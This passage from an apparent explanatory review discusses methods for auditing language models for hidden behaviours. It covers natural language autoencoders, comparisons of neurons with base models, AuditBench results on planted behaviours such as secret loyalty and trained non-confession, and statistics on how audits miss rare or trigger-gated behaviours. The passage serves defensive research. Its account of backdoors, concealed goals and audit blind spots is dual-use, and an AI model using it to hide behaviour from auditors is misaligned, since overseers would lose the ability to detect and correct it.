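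Tests by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the objection some support. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's text alone whether the mark had influenced the answer. Because the mark's influence was already known, this tests whether the text explains why the model answered as it did.

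The judge's results improved only during the first 100 steps of training, although the reconstructions kept getting better after that. Two other abilities, mentioning a plausible method for a mathematics problem and identifying the period of a book, got worse with further training. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

Bazzani and Mossing offer another interpretation of the result on misleading marks. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case no explanation of them could do much better. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Whichever interpretation is right, an auditor who wants to know whether a hint caused an answer should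 remove the hint and ask the question again.

NLAs do better at bringing out information that the model has but doesn't report. Qwen3-8B inferred a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and a book's period more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the original documents. This held for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so in these cases an auditor could also have used a stronger model to read the documents.

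Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training made the NLA's statements about the text more accurate, but doing so throughout training made its explanations vague. The judge can only check claims about the text, so this method doesn't address the doubt about claims of purpose. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges explanations one claim at a time, but its definition of faithfulness leaves out whether a claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

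Šekrst and Geld propose that the auditor edit the claim about purpose and reconstruct the activations again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, its score gives the claim no support. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They also want tools to show claims of purpose separately and mark them as hypotheses until they pass such a test.

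### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model. The fine-tuned models had one of three kinds of planted behaviour. Some had a backdoor, which appears only after a trigger, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some had picked up a trait from training data that seemed unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours.

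Auditing methods that use a model's weights are especially valuable against backdoors, because a change in a neuron's weights is present even if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored badly on questions that tested this knowledge, which alone would have suggested that the training had worked. But examining the neurons indicated that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

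Other ways of comparing models can also detect planted behaviours. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a word secret. They applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to the difference between each model's activations and its original version's, and recovered the secret word for most models.

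Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by comparing a model with its earlier version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject left strong biases in the activations, and that simple comparisons revealed the subject. A behaviour that arises gradually during broad training might leave no such trace. The comparison also can't reveal a behaviour that both versions share.

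### Results on 56 models

The auditing game uses one model with one motive. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, using either synthetic documents or example conversations, and then one of two methods to teach the model not to confess.

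An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. The agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
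| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools thus did not use the model's internals. SAE features helped little on any type of model. The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, but they made almost no difference on models trained on conversations.

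The result for SAEs applies to one way of using them. The tool listed the 50 most active features at each token of 50 general prompts. It didn't compare the altered model with the original Llama, which might have ranked the relevant features higher. It also dropped every position where the top features had no common theme, on the assumption that such positions were noise. If a feature for a secret loyalty were active among 49 unrelated ones, the agent wouldn't see it.

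Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Agents sometimes barely used the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or saw the evidence but didn't reach the right hypothesis. An accurate list of explanations therefore may not improve an audit, and researchers have to test the whole procedure to find out whether it does.

The agent's success also depended on its inputs. It identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 with the transcripts from automated tests. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37 with the transcripts. Most of the automated tests were about high-stakes sabotage, so they suited some behaviours much better than others.

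Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models trained on conversations. The Haiku model in the auditing game also learned about reward models from synthetic documents, so the NLA results may come from a relatively easy kind of target.

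### False leads

A ranking gives the auditor neurons to investigate even if the model has no hidden behaviour. The contrast rule that Herring and colleagues used, for example, always keeps the top 0.1% of neurons, which would be about 459 of the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B. False leads can also outnumber real ones when there is a hidden behaviour. If a ranking catches all 20 neurons behind a behaviour but wrongly flags 0.1% of the neurons in the same model, only 20 of the 479 flagged neurons, or about 4%, are worth pursuing.

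Looking for themes among the explanations doesn't solve the problem. In Monitor, three neurons with similar explanations are enough to form a cluster. If 1% of the explanations in a catalogue concern weapons, 459 neurons picked at random will include at least three with such explanations about 84% of the time. An auditor watching for a dozen worrying subjects can expect to find some of them by chance.

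Repeating the ranking on a second set of prompts helps if the errors are random. At the same error rate, only 0.1% of the 459 false leads, or about half a neuron on average, would come up again. But errors with a common cause, such as a difference in prompt length, will reappear. A null test on a model without the behaviour can help identify these.

### How an audit can miss a behaviour

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it appears on none of n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for three values of p and three audit sizes n.

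| Behaviour appears on | 50 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 61% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 95% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of inputs, an auditor needs to test about 3/p inputs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. For a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 inputs, that is 300,000 inputs. A service with a million conversations a day would produce that behaviour about ten times a day.

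The calculation assumes the audit's inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. If the behaviour needs a secret phrase, p may be zero for ordinary prompts, and running more of them won't help. The calculation also assumes the auditor notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the auditor notices only a fraction d of occurrences, the probability of missing them all becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ. With 3,000 inputs and a behaviour that appears once in 1,000, the chance of missing it entirely is 5% if the auditor notices every case and 55% if the auditor notices one in five.

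Explanations can lower d in several ways. A unit that did not activate on the text used to build the catalogue has no useful exemplars, so its entry may be blank or describe noise. Other entries describe only the strongest activations, so an auditor investigating bad tax advice would probably skip a neuron labelled "recipes" that also responds, more weakly, to tax law. Rankings can also change with the settings, so another auditor might never see that neuron on the list.

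Filters like those in Monitor and the SAE tool in *AuditBench* remove more units before anyone reads their explanations. They make the output easier to read, but they can also remove an important unit with a dull explanation, like the neuron for sums ending in 1.

A behaviour may also involve too many units for any one to stand out. If 400 neurons each account for 0.25% of an answer, a list that includes only neurons responsible for at least 0.5% will be empty, even though the 400 together account for the whole answer. The neurons may still represent related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found for the recall of facts, but an auditor has to read far down the full ranking or use a method that combines the units to see this.

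The explainer can also fail, and an auditor who uses only one cannot easily notice when it repeats a mistake across many units. An NLA's verbaliser is a copy of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even if the original model would not, because its training rewards a complete account of the activations. They also warn that the model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. Using explainers from different developers and testing a sample of their explanations by experiment would reduce the risk of error. A model or its developer might also try to defeat the audit, and success rates from ordinary tests would then overstate how well the audit works.

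### Confirming a behaviour and ruling one out

A claim that a model has a certain behaviour is about what the model does on some inputs. If the shopping assistant recommends the brand in 80% of requests and an otherwise identical product under another name in 20%, and this holds on new requests, it favours the brand. This would be true even if all the explanations that led the auditor to test for it were wrong.

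A motive or belief is harder to confirm. In the auditing game, the researchers knew the motive because they had planted it. For Opus 4.6, researchers could confirm that the model switched languages and find matching training data, but they could only check indirectly whether it believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that the usual advice to check an explanation by independent means is hardest to follow for hidden aims and strategic deception, where auditors need it most.

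The claim that a model has no hidden behaviour is about every input it might receive. No audit can try them all, and a list of harmless explanations can't stand in for the inputs the auditor didn't try. A clean result still counts for something, and how much depends on how often the same audit finds such behaviours when they are present:

probability after a clean result = b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + 1 − b)

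Here b is the probability before the audit that the model has a hidden behaviour, and s is the audit's success rate. The formula assumes that behavioural tests eliminate all false leads. If b is 10% and the audit finds no hidden behaviour, the probability falls to 4.5% at *AuditBench*'s best success rate, 58.0%. It falls to 6.7% at the 35.5% success rate for chat alone, and only to 8.6% at 15%, the NLA's highest success rate in the auditing game.

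These success rates apply to the behaviours that researchers planted, and in *AuditBench* they varied greatly with the method of planting. Developers can get a more relevant rate by copying their own model, planting behaviours like the ones they fear in the copies, and having auditors examine the copies and the original without knowing which is which. This gives a success rate for those behaviours in that model, but not for behaviours that nobody thought to plant.
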